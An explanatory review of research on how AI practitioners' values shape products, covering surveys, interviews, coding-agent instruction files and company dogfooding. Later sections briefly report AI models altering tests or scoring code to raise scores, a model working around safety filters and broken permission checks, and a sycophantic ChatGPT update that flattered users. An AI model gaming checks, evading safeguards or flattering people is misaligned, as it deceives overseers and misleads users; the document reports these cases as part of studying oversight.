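Women were more likely than men to feel that their employer valued their opinions. Black respondents were more likely to feel this than White respondents, and people from the Global South more likely than people from the Global North. Most of the women lived in the Global South (66 of 90) and most of the men lived in the Global North (82 of 94), so the survey cannot show whether gender or region explains who felt valued.

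Women in the Global South reported more influence on the product than women in the Global North, and so did men in the Global South. This suggests that region matters more than gender, although the sample included only 12 men living in the Global South.

Seventy-two of the respondents were South African, and Olson and colleagues suggest two reasons they might have more of a say. One is Ubuntu, a philosophy widespread in sub-Saharan Africa that emphasises communal responsibility and decisions by consensus. The other is South Africa's approach to corporate governance, which gives weight to employees and communities as well as shareholders. The survey did not measure either. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, which could produce the same pattern without any difference in how companies treat their staff.

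Commercial pressure seems to make it harder for practitioners to consider ethics. Of 22 respondents whose employers put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with considering ethical issues, as did 14 of 25 whose employers put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, but practitioners in many other studies describe the same pressures.

Olson and colleagues also asked whether employees' identities, such as their race or gender, affected which ethical issues they prioritised. About 43% said "definitely not", and 29% gave the same answer about employees' political views. Yet Jakesch and colleagues found that political views predicted how much weight people gave to fairness. Practitioners may misjudge where their colleagues' priorities come from, and perhaps where their own do.

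### What practitioners say they would do

In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 68 of 181 respondents (38%) said that their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The researchers did not ask whether they complied. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) asked developers what they would do in such a situation. They used responses from 421 developers in Silicon Valley, which the research firm RIWI collected in 2024. The journal *Information, Communication and Society* published the study online in January 2026.

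More than half of the developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. They were then asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms in their work, such as a request for a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% would refuse or escalate the issue.

The exact wording matters. IT Brew, a technology news site, reported that 74% would implement a feature that restricts certain freedoms, but did not mention the pressure. The example is also milder than the general question. Many ordinary security features, such as a log of who enters a building, could help a government watch people, and a developer might agree to build one without thinking it restricts anybody's freedom.

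The 74% probably includes people with different attitudes. Over half of the social media employees chose the answer "I would do it without significant objection". Others in the 74% may have meant that they would object first and then comply. Miklian and Hoelscher provide the full questionnaire only on request, so readers of the published study cannot check how it separated these positions. They suggest that developers comply because they fear for their jobs, feel a sense of duty or think that someone else would build the feature anyway. Their figures do not show how common each reason is, or how many developers saw nothing wrong with the request.

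If everyone answered both questions, the two results together imply that at least 24% of the developers both regretted a past project and said they would build the surveillance feature. For these developers, sincere moral regret about earlier work was apparently not enough to make them expect to refuse next time.

About 15% of the sample, roughly 60 people, worked on products meant to support democracy, such as fact-checking tools and online voting systems. Of these developers, 68% said they had seen their product unintentionally undermine the ideals it was supposed to serve. The group is small, and its members may pay closer attention to such harm than other developers do.

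### What students would give up

People can easily say they would refuse a hypothetical request, but a job search involves real choices. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of computer science students in Canada and the United States with the companies they applied to. The researchers emailed university departments and professors, posted on university forums on Reddit, and received 129 responses. Most of their figures concern the 90 respondents who were in their final year or had recently graduated. Nearly all came from universities that required some teaching on ethics.

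Abdalla and colleagues told participants that their survey was about students' job-search preferences. This was meant to reduce non-response bias, which arises when people who skip a survey differ from those who answer it. The researchers first asked which companies participants had applied to and then asked about specific ethical issues, so that the sensitive questions would not affect the earlier answers. Participants also had to rank ethics against other considerations, so they could not call everything important. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31 (lower means higher priority), followed by professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Ethical concerns came last of the six, at 5.01.

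About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Some had applied to a company connected to a concern they had expressed, such as military use of their work. The survey showed these respondents examples of the connection and asked for their reaction. Only 55% explicitly said they were now less likely to apply. Among those who said the information would not change their decision, about a fifth cited prestige and salary, and a similar share said such companies were impossible to avoid or offered another moral argument. One student wrote, "More money (and to an extent, prestige) means further compromised morals."

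The students who gave these answers may still care about ethics. Several were desperate for any job in computing, and a large company has many teams that do no work on weapons or surveillance. Students who apply can also turn down an offer. Even so, the ranking revealed a trade-off that a rating scale would have missed.

Students also thought they cared more than others in their field. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, only 1% thought this was the typical view in computing. If most students underestimate their peers' concern, they may keep quiet at work because they expect no support. But the same gap would appear if students exaggerated their own concern to look good and described everyone else more candidly. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how far to trust the answers.

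### Bias, self-selection and hypothetical questions

Social desirability bias should make people overstate their values and understate their willingness to do harm. The share of developers who would really build the surveillance feature may therefore be higher than 74%. Researchers can reduce this bias with a list experiment. They give half the participants a list of, say, four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have built a feature that I thought was wrong." Participants report only how many statements are true of them. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who have built such a feature, and nobody has to admit to it individually.

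Self-selection is harder to correct. Abdalla et al. note that people who complete surveys without payment are often more socially engaged, which makes the low rank of ethics in their results more striking. Paying participants instead attracts people who take surveys for money. Baldwin et al. and Olson et al. both recruited through Prolific in August 2024, so some people may have answered both surveys.

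Random sampling does not remove the problem, because people can decline to answer. Researchers emailed a survey to 8,000 Microsoft developers for *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where developers want AI in their own work. The sample was random, stratified to cover different roles, teams and regions, and 1,193 people (14.9%) responded. Suppose that 60% of respondents to such a survey say their employer listens to them. The true share across the whole sample would be 9% if all the nonrespondents would have said no, and 94% if they would all have said yes. The real figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but emailing more people would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same.

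Hypothetical questions have a different weakness, because people may not know what they would do. A developer may give in to a request she expected to refuse when her manager is in the room, or refuse one she expected to carry out. It would be better to ask developers about the last time an employer requested something they considered wrong, what they did and what was eventually released. The answer would often need more explanation than a questionnaire allows. Widder, Zhen and colleagues, for example, supplemented 115 survey responses about ethical concerns with 21 interviews.

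## Interviews and fieldwork inside companies

Researchers have interviewed practitioners to learn where personal values enter AI development, how one person's values come to affect a whole team, and why they often don't. A few have also watched practitioners at work.

### How practitioners reason

The 40 developers whom Griffin and colleagues interviewed often encountered ethical questions in the middle of technical work. One wanted to check whether a product worked equally well for people of all races, but had no data on users' race because ethics guidance had once advised companies not to collect it unless a product needed it. The developer could infer race from other information, but that also raises ethical problems. Wanting to treat users well is a reason both to protect their privacy and to test for bias, so it does not settle the question.

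This developer could consult policy experts at the company, but few of the others could. Griffin and colleagues asked developers where they had gone for help with an ethical problem, or would go if they had one. Fifteen named colleagues they trusted, 11 named their managers, and only four had access to experts. One would have asked the community that the system affected. Developers therefore mostly compare their moral judgment with that of colleagues, who are likely to have similar training and the same deadlines. Only 12 of the 40 had been taught any ethics at university, and only one of them had taken a whole course on it. Sixteen had ethics training at work, but it covered little beyond research integrity, data security and privacy.

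For *Transmuting values in artificial intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Bennett (2023) interviewed 24 practitioners and observed work in an industry research lab. Their moral values were closely connected with their intellectual ones. For example, a researcher may check where a dataset came from out of both scientific rigour and concern for the people whose data it contains. When making ethical decisions, practitioners often relied on rules of thumb about relationships and character. One such rule might be to ask what a respected colleague would think. These rules are closer to Hagendorff's virtues than to the lists of principles he criticised.

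*Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity* (Bennett, 2025) reports that practitioners relied on intuition and creative problem-solving when a situation was uncertain. The fieldwork followed one practitioner in an industry lab, who may not be typical.

Practitioners with the same job can reason differently about the same problem. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who design, build, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision. Each participant spent about half an hour on three hypothetical dilemmas set in manufacturing. In one, an agent that schedules workers' shifts puts some groups at a disadvantage. Roberts and Zarrin expected participants to weigh values such as fairness and privacy, drawn from the list of 12 in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, but most rarely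 did.

Some participants focused mainly on the customer. They asked what was legal and what the customer wanted, and saw the agent as a neutral tool. A software engineer asked whether it would be OneNote's fault if someone used the note-taking program to plan a robbery. Others focused on design and looked for technical safeguards, such as requiring a person to make the final decision. Those who focused on ethics argued that a provider has duties beyond the law and its customers' wishes.

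Most participants favoured one kind of reasoning throughout the dilemmas. One product manager gave mainly ethical reasons in eight of the ten parts, while a second usually reasoned about the customer and a third about design. They had the same job title, so the difference is some evidence that personal outlook affects judgment. But the sample is tiny, the dilemmas were hypothetical and nobody had to build anything. The results also don't show which participants were more ethical, since a manager who leaves a decision to the customer may believe that the customer has a right to make it.

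Even people who share a moral purpose can disagree about what it requires. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The interviewees worked in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Many were sincerely committed to the cause, but their profession and institution affected which problems they recognised as ethical.

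Developers may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator might see such a feature as a useful lead, while someone who supports survivors would worry that using it could expose sex workers to the police. Because choosing features looks like a technical decision, people who would object may never hear about it. People's jobs therefore affect what Rest calls moral sensitivity, or whether they notice an ethical issue, before their values can guide their response.

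### Personal values and company values

An employer can also influence what its employees value. For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 employees, 13 of them in engineering, at five digital technology companies in the UK between June 2021 and March 2022. Most participants knew their company's official values well and said these came up in everyday conversation.

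Employees learned the values largely from one another's behaviour. One was confident that an overloaded colleague would drop everything to help, even if the two had not been in contact for two years. Another said that people would make disapproving comments in the corridor about a newcomer with a big ego. Maile and colleagues conclude that official values guide conduct when both leaders and junior staff visibly act on them, and when the values match how the company really works.

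Most participants said that their own values matched the company's, as most of Rani and colleagues' respondents did. Some had joined because the company's values appealed to them, others said they would struggle to stay if their values and the company's conflicted, and several thought that working there had changed what they cared about. A developer's concern for users may therefore come partly from her employer, even if she experiences it as her own. But one founder said that a young company's values come disproportionately from the person who started it.

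The study probably gives a favourable picture of the industry. The researchers approached companies through senior directors and human resources staff, and a company with a poor ethical culture had little reason to take part. Some of the values participants discussed most, such as teamwork and putting the customer first, are not specifically moral, since a team can cooperate well on a product that harms people who are not its customers.

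### From one person's concern to a changed product

A developer's values affect other people's work only if they enter a discussion or a routine. Katie Shilton, who studies ethics in technology design, calls work practices that open such discussions "values levers." Do-Ngoc and Carmel write that these practices can turn ethical reflection into features and decisions. For example, the company behind the transcription app might require a short written reason for every new type of data it collects. The developer whose manager wants to log users' locations would have to explain why transcription needs them, and her team would see that it does not. She would not have to start an argument about ethics, because everyone has to answer the same question.

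Routines like this usually need someone to defend them. In some software teams, a privacy champion does this by pressing colleagues to protect users' data. Mohammad Tahaei and colleagues studied this role in 2021. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on internal advocates for privacy and security. These advocates depend on persuasion because technology companies often make decisions through discussion and influence instead of formal rank.

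Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One, whom they call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead, she learned their jargon and offered to help them make a better product. Richmond Wong found in 2021 that user experience designers, who plan how people interact with a product, also use quiet tactics. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe these as "soft resistance" within the limits organisations set. Such tactics avoid confrontation but can hide the moral reason for a change. If colleagues accept a bias test only because it improves the product, they may drop it when it no longer does.

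In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) describe how a machine learning researcher's concerns changed what his team was building. He was working on facial identification, which establishes who is in a picture. He tried to think of an ethically unproblematic use for it, but could imagine only problematic ones, such as border control and police stations. He raised his concerns about bias and surveillance with his managers. To persuade them, he argued that the team had too few staff for identification and should work on facial verification, an easier task that checks whether two pictures show the same person. The project changed direction. He later said that working remotely had helped, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

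This researcher went through all four of Rest's steps, and his values explain why he objected, but they do not fully explain why he succeeded. His managers might have accepted the argument about staffing from someone with no moral concerns, or abandoned identification later for the same reason. The evidence is also his own account of a change in the project, and it doesn't show what customers eventually received.

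An openly moral argument can be riskier. Another interviewee, worried that a job-matching application did not vet employers properly, quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior managers. The interviewee said a director warned them that their career in the aid sector was more or less over. But confrontation sometimes works. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

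Some practitioners resist without telling anyone. One who had to build a system to get past spam filters deliberately built it badly. This may protect users for a while, but colleagues learn nothing from it, and the company can give the task to someone else.

### What stops a concern

Many concerns get no further than the first manager. A developer in Griffin and colleagues' study worked on a model that set how much a bank would lend to people with no credit history. The model set much lower amounts for women than for men. When the developer reported this, the manager replied, "it is what it is". Three of the four developers who described this kind of ethical distress left their team or company.

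Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues more about their lack of authority than about outright opposition. Product teams were mostly agreeable, but ethics workers could not require them to change anything. Release dates were a constant problem. Company leaders set them to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money that an ethical review would need. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model, when any serious objection would mean a delay. Ethics workers had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage.

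Performance measures made their position worse. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefit of preventing harm is hard to express in those terms. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that ignoring harmful activity would lose the company more money than limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company continued to put engagement first. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations like these break up the relationships that persuasion depends on, and new staff may repeat what a previous team has already tried.

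Under these conditions, the risk falls on the person who speaks up. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave started the AI ethics work at his company, but left because he thought he would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a serious problem appeared around a launch. Many interviewees said people from marginalised groups were more likely to face such pressure.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd argued more broadly in 2019, according to Ali and colleagues, that ethics work conflicts with three ways of thinking common in technology companies. Technological solutionism is the belief that technology can solve most problems. Meritocracy gives authority to the people the industry considers most able, and market fundamentalism treats the market as the proper judge of what to build. These beliefs may explain why well-meaning employees still resist ethical advice.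 For example, someone who trusts technical solutions will probably prefer to adjust a model, even when it would be better not to use AI for that feature. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had seen this happen.

Widder and colleagues found in a 2022 survey and follow-up interviews that a concern is harder to resolve the more of the business it calls into question. Participants' concerns ranged from a single bug to the purpose of the whole organisation. Most participants were experienced software engineers, and the sample was not limited to AI.

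| Subject of the concern | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible safety error in simulations of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some people flood insurance | The client refused a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | Telecommunications software that the engineer suspected of enabling surveillance | He felt powerless because customers already had the product, and reduced his effort |
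| The organisation's purpose | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in a complaint that amounted to closing the business |

The amount of work a change requires from the employer may matter as much as the scope of the concern. An engineer working on a workplace app objected to tracking employees everywhere and proposed a modest change to one feature, switching the tracking off when they left the site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work. The facial identification researcher questioned the aim of an entire project and succeeded, perhaps because his alternative was easier.

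Engineers also differ in how much they risk by objecting. Some told Widder and colleagues that savings, or having no dependants, had made it easier to object. One no longer needed his salary after receiving life insurance money when his father died. Others had families to support. An interviewee said that Indian engineers on the American H-1B visa, which depends on having a job, often have to find new work quickly or leave the country if they lose theirs. People with the same values may therefore behave very differently, and anyone who judges engineers' values by whether they object will underestimate those with the most to lose.

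Objecting can be painful even for people with savings. The engineer who lost the argument about flood insurance described the confrontation with his client as one of the most terrifying moments of his life. He became more cynical and tried not to get too involved in later jobs, so that it would be easier to leave. Resigning does not always stop a project. One company hired someone else, but in another case the client cancelled the work after a contractor left.

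### From lone advocates to formal roles

The position of people who raise ethical concerns has changed since the first of these studies. Deng and colleagues found that earlier research usually described individual advocates who improvised, including developers who discovered biases by chance or began an informal check after a chat at the water cooler. Research since 2023 more often describes staff with formal responsibilities, such as responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Many practitioners now report established procedures for testing fairness, and some have performance targets that include documenting how a model behaves.

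Part of this apparent change could come from the samples, if later researchers recruited more specialists. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. Deng and colleagues report that these practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible AI work. However, they were also three years further into their careers, and the release of ChatGPT had made AI a much more prominent subject. Both could have made them more aware of AI ethics without changing how they worked.

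Formal roles have not guaranteed that responsible AI work gets high priority. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners who recognise its importance do not always put it first in their daily work, and often lack the training and organisational support to do it well. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws apply, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. Maile and colleagues note that large technology firms have also made many people in their ethics teams redundant.

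With formal roles, whether anyone looks for a problem probably depends less on personal values. If every model has to pass a fairness test, even developers who don't care about fairness must run it. But values still affect how people do the work. When an ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no legal standard or other clear answer. Someone then has to choose the score, which requires a moral judgment about how much unfairness is acceptable.

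Having an ethics specialist can also make other employees feel less responsible. Some product teams in the same study saw ethics as somebody else's problem and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even though the product teams understood the model better. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had held formal ethics positions, yet they still needed allies and diplomacy to get anything done. A formal ethics position can ensure that someone is there to raise concerns, but what happens to those concerns may still depend on how much that person and their colleagues care.

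### What interviews leave out

Companies influence who can speak to researchers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Griffin and colleagues agreed with participants not to discuss specific projects or companies, which protected the developers but made it impossible to trace a concern into a particular product. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had already had ethical concerns, so their study cannot show how common such concerns are.

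An interview also usually gives only one side of a disagreement. The client in the flood insurance case may have had reasons that the engineer did not know or mention. Ali and colleagues did interview a director outside the ethics teams. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and denied noticing any ethical problem close to a launch or afterwards, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. If the researchers had spoken only to people like him, they might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

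Ethical choices are especially hard to study through interviews when they seemed purely technical to the people who made them. Practitioners may also remember a dispute differently once they know how it ended, and they cannot reliably say what would have happened if someone with different values had been in their job.

### Values in instructions to coding agents

Software repositories, which store code and its history, do not rely on people's memories because they preserve what developers wrote at the time. They have become a source of evidence about values as developers hand over more programming to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on a person's instructions.

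A coding agent can make ethical choices that look like technical details. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent adding a feature may also decide how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal details go into a log, and whether blind people can use a new screen with a screen reader. A developer then approves the code, perhaps without anyone having made these choices deliberately. They link this to ethical fading, in which people fail to see the moral side of a decision. In the transcription app, an agent might add users' locations to a log because many other apps record them. The developer would see a few lines among hundreds, whereas she might have objected if someone had asked her to log locations.

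Developers can try to prevent this by writing their values into the agent's instructions. Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md with instructions for coding agents. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 repositories and selected six examples. One file contained a test for bias, which compares how a system treats people with the same qualifications but different names, such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel. Another had an instruction to use language that non-native English speakers could understand, and a third had one to avoid moral lectures. A fourth included the instruction to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI". The person who wrote that may have cared as much as the person who wrote the bias test, but Treude and colleagues doubt that an agent could turn it into any concrete change in behaviour.

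Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, measured how often the files that configure coding agents include ethics-related statements. They collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used two language models to classify whether each section of a file reflected any of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which include fairness, privacy and accountability, and checked samples by hand. They found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories.

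Most of these statements concerned the people who build the software. Accountability usually meant that the agent must ask for human approval, and transparency meant that it must explain its work and report it honestly to developers. Statements about the software's users were less common, and those about society or the environment were rare. By contrast, practitioners such as the engineer in Rani and colleagues' study talk about putting themselves in the user's position. The difference may partly reflect the files' purpose, which is to tell an agent how to work with a development team.

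The 39.4% figure does not measure how many developers act on their values. Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched one of the principles, and they acknowledge that some may just reflect good engineering practice. A developer might forbid an agent to log personal data out of concern for users, or because the company's lawyers insisted. Private company repositories may also contain different instructions from public ones. Above all, Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow these instructions. Treude and colleagues propose testing this by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without the file.

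Coding agents may also change how much power developers have. One engineer told Widder and colleagues that developers had a responsibility to be stubborn about ethics because the work could not get done without them. That argument is weaker if an agent can do the work. A developer who isn't writing the code also can't resist by writing it badly. But a developer who writes one sentence in an instruction file could influence every change that agents make to a product, and few individual programmers have had that much influence. The interviews by Griffin, Maile and Widder and their colleagues took place in 2021 and 2022, before coding agents were in common use, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

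Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams list the choices an agent must refer to a person, such as how long to keep data, and back up written instructions with automatic checks where possible. They also advise reviewers to look for changes to the tests. The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that some advanced models had altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores, so passing a test is weaker evidence if the agent could have rewritten it. Cheong and colleagues based this advice mainly on philosophical writing about AI agents in general and have not tried it with software teams.

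## Testing software as a user would

An automatic test can find only the kinds of fault its writer thought of, so many developers also use the product themselves and judge it as a user would. Rani and colleagues interviewed an engineer who is always the first to use what he builds.

Companies that ask their whole staff to test software this way call it dogfooding, from the phrase "eating your own dog food". The term spread through Microsoft after 1988, when the manager Paul Maritz used it in an email urging a colleague to increase employees' use of one of the company's networking products. A few years later, the developers of the Windows NT operating system worked on computers that ran each day's new version. A programmer who introduced a serious fault held up everyone else, so programmers had a strong reason to be careful. Windows developers usually started with very early versions, and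 other employees joined once the software was more stable.

### How AI companies try out their own products

Anthropic's staff call the practice "ant fooding". Cat Wu, who works on the company's coding agent Claude Code, described it to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Anthropic first gives new features to its employees and some early customers. A feature must attract a set number of active users, and keep enough of them, before the company releases it. Staff began using auto mode in January 2026, and the public got it in late March. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one.

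According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), experienced employees spend significant time talking to each new model before launch. In these informal "vibe checks", they judge whether the answers feel helpful, respectful and consistent with the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI also runs automatic evaluations and gives the model to a small number of users to see how they react.

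Employees can also test a system by trying to misuse it as a malicious user might, which the industry calls red teaming. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a team that completed more than 350 such exercises in 2025. Red teaming reveals different faults from dogfooding, because someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot has no particular reason to notice that it flatters people.

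Dogfooding the most capable models has become a risk, because an agent that misbehaves can do damage inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company required alignment evaluations before employees could use the model. These evaluations test whether a model stays within the limits people have set for it. OpenAI then restricted use for a period before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. What the company learned from internal use shaped the safeguards for the public release.

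Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, while the company was monitoring staff use. Such monitoring can find faults that no single tester would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a rate of 0.01%, someone would have to read about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Finding such cases therefore depends far more on how much use the company monitors than on how much any one tester cares.

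### What developers can learn by being users

The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote the typesetting program TeX, concluded in 1989 that the designer of a new system should also be its first large-scale user and write its first manual. He thought he would otherwise have missed hundreds of improvements. A developer who uses her own product runs into a confusing screen when it gets in her way, and she knows how to fix it.

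The same habit can make an ethical principle concrete. The developer of the transcription app can cite data minimisation as an objection to the location log, but her manager can always suggest a justification for keeping it. If she runs the log on her own phone for a week and then opens the file, she might find her home, her child's school and a visit to a clinic, all linked to her account. She can then ask who in the company can read the file, when it will be deleted and whether she would accept this from another company. In Rest's terms, the exercise helps with moral sensitivity, and it may also help with motivation, since the risk is no longer abstract.

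An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 provides some evidence that human testers can sense problems that measurements don't detect. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, but began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. It later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

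The testers had noticed a real problem, but their unease changed nothing before the launch because OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such judgments, even when the measurements look good. This gives a tester's conscience, or at least her taste, a formal role in the decision.

It is harder to tell whether imagining the user's position improves software more generally. In a 2024 study of software developers, Hashini Gunatilake and colleagues used an empathy test, observation and interviews to identify what helps developers empathise with users and what prevents it. For *The Role of Empathy in Software Engineering* (2025), they interviewed 22 developers and other people involved in software projects about the effects of empathy. Participants said it improved working relationships and helped them understand what users need. These are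 perceptions, however, and the researchers did not compare software from more and less empathetic teams.

Experiments outside software engineering suggest that empathy for a group may not lead people to consult its members, which is the most useful next step. Michelle Nario-Redmond and colleagues (2017) had students simulate disabilities such as low vision and hearing loss. The students felt warmer towards disabled people afterwards, but in the second of two experiments they were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on accessibility.

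Trying to imagine someone's point of view doesn't reliably make people better at understanding it. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on this in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). Participants who took another person's perspective made less self-centred guesses, but their guesses were no more accurate, and they were sometimes more confident in them. Talking to the other person improved accuracy. The tasks were close to what a developer does when she asks herself what users would want, though none of the participants was designing software.

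### Designers who take themselves as typical users

Sociologists of technology had already criticised this habit. In 1995 Madeleine Akrich used the name "I-methodology" for the way designers set aside their professional role and rely on their own experience to consider the product as an ordinary person would. The problem is that designers may not be much like the product's other users.

*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Nelly Oudshoorn, Els Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra, 2004) includes a study of Amsterdam's Digital City, an online community that opened in 1994 and was meant for everyone. Its designers were mostly men who enjoyed new technology. They did little to find out what other users wanted and relied largely on their own tastes, so the system suited people who liked exploring computers. About nine in ten of its early users were men, but most people online at the time were men, so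 this figure does not show how many women the design put off. The case is better evidence that designers can sincerely want to include everyone and still have a narrow idea of the user. Because they were designing for everybody, they saw no need to study particular groups of users.

Something similar can happen in a company that dogfoods constantly. Wu told Willison that she had not understood why anyone would want to control a Claude Code session on their laptop from a phone, because she never needed to. Many colleagues loved the feature, and after its release she heard from people who used it every night from the couch. Testing across the company corrected her view, but these users were still largely programmers. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries its products with technical customers before extending them to broader audiences. Such customers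 are good at finding and describing bugs, but they are less likely to have the difficulties of someone who has never used an agent.

Even employees who resemble the customers may be using a different product. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the bug got past code reviews, automatic tests and dogfooding. Two unrelated experiments had made it difficult to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic credited users' reports with allowing it to fix the problem, and decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version. Microsoft had a similar problem. Its chief information officer said in 2008 that its staff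 were always upgrading from test versions, so they didn't go through what customers did.

The false consensus effect probably underlies the tendency to take oneself as typical. People who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House demonstrated this with Stanford students in 1977. In one study, students imagined that a crew had filmed them praising a supermarket and now wanted permission to use the film in a television advertisement. Those who would give permission estimated that about 76% of people would do so, while those who would refuse estimated about 57%. In another, the researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed expected 62% of their peers to agree, while those who refused expected only 33% to agree.

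The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that using oneself as evidence about other people can be rational, because a person who knows nothing else about a population has a sample of one and should give it some weight. But developers can usually get better evidence, and people seem to overweight their own case even when they have such evidence. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that participants did this even when they knew how 20 randomly chosen people had answered, and even when the researchers had taught them about the bias. A warning in a training course is therefore unlikely to be enough.

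Two studies of privacy offer some direct evidence. Awanthika Senarath and Nalin Arachchilage (2018) gave 36 developers a design task and told them to protect users' privacy. They found that the developers' personal opinions about privacy interfered with their work on the task. Swapneel Sheth, Gail Kaiser and Walid Maalej (2014) analysed 408 survey responses from users and developers. Developers clearly preferred technical measures such as anonymising data, and thought privacy laws and policies were less effective than users did. A developer who would feel safe knowing that her own data was anonymous may not think to tell users that theirs is, though they have no way to check.

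Jakesch and colleagues found that practitioners' values differ only modestly from the public's on average, so differences in circumstances may matter more. The developer who reads her own location log might not mind it, because nobody is looking for her, but someone hiding from a violent former partner would. The app also records other people in the meeting, who may not be users, and a developer who thinks only as the account holder will overlook them.

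### How many testers a rare fault needs

Suppose a fault in the transcription app affects 2% of its users. If the company picks ten testers at random from those who use the app, each has a 98% chance of being unaffected, so the chance that all ten are unaffected is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance that at least one tester has the problem. To raise this to 95%, the company needs 149 testers.

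That is the chance of including an affected person, who must still notice the fault and report it. If only half of affected testers do both, the company needs 299 testers. Employees are particularly likely to stay silent if they have learned to work around a problem or assume a colleague has already reported it.

However, faults often affect mainly one group. Suppose the 2% of users for whom the app fails all have a particular accent. If people with that accent make up 5% of users, the app fails for 40% of them.

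| Who tests the app | Chance of including someone affected |
|---|---|
| 10 people drawn at random from all users | 18% |
| 149 people drawn at random from all users | 95% |
| 6 people drawn at random from those with the accent | 95% |
| Any number of employees, none with the accent | 0% |

Six well-chosen testers are as good as 149 random ones, and a team with nobody from the affected group cannot experience the fault, however careful it is. The team could still find it by testing recordings of other people's speech, but only if someone thinks to do so. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found a difference of this kind in speech recognition systems from five large technology companies, which had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

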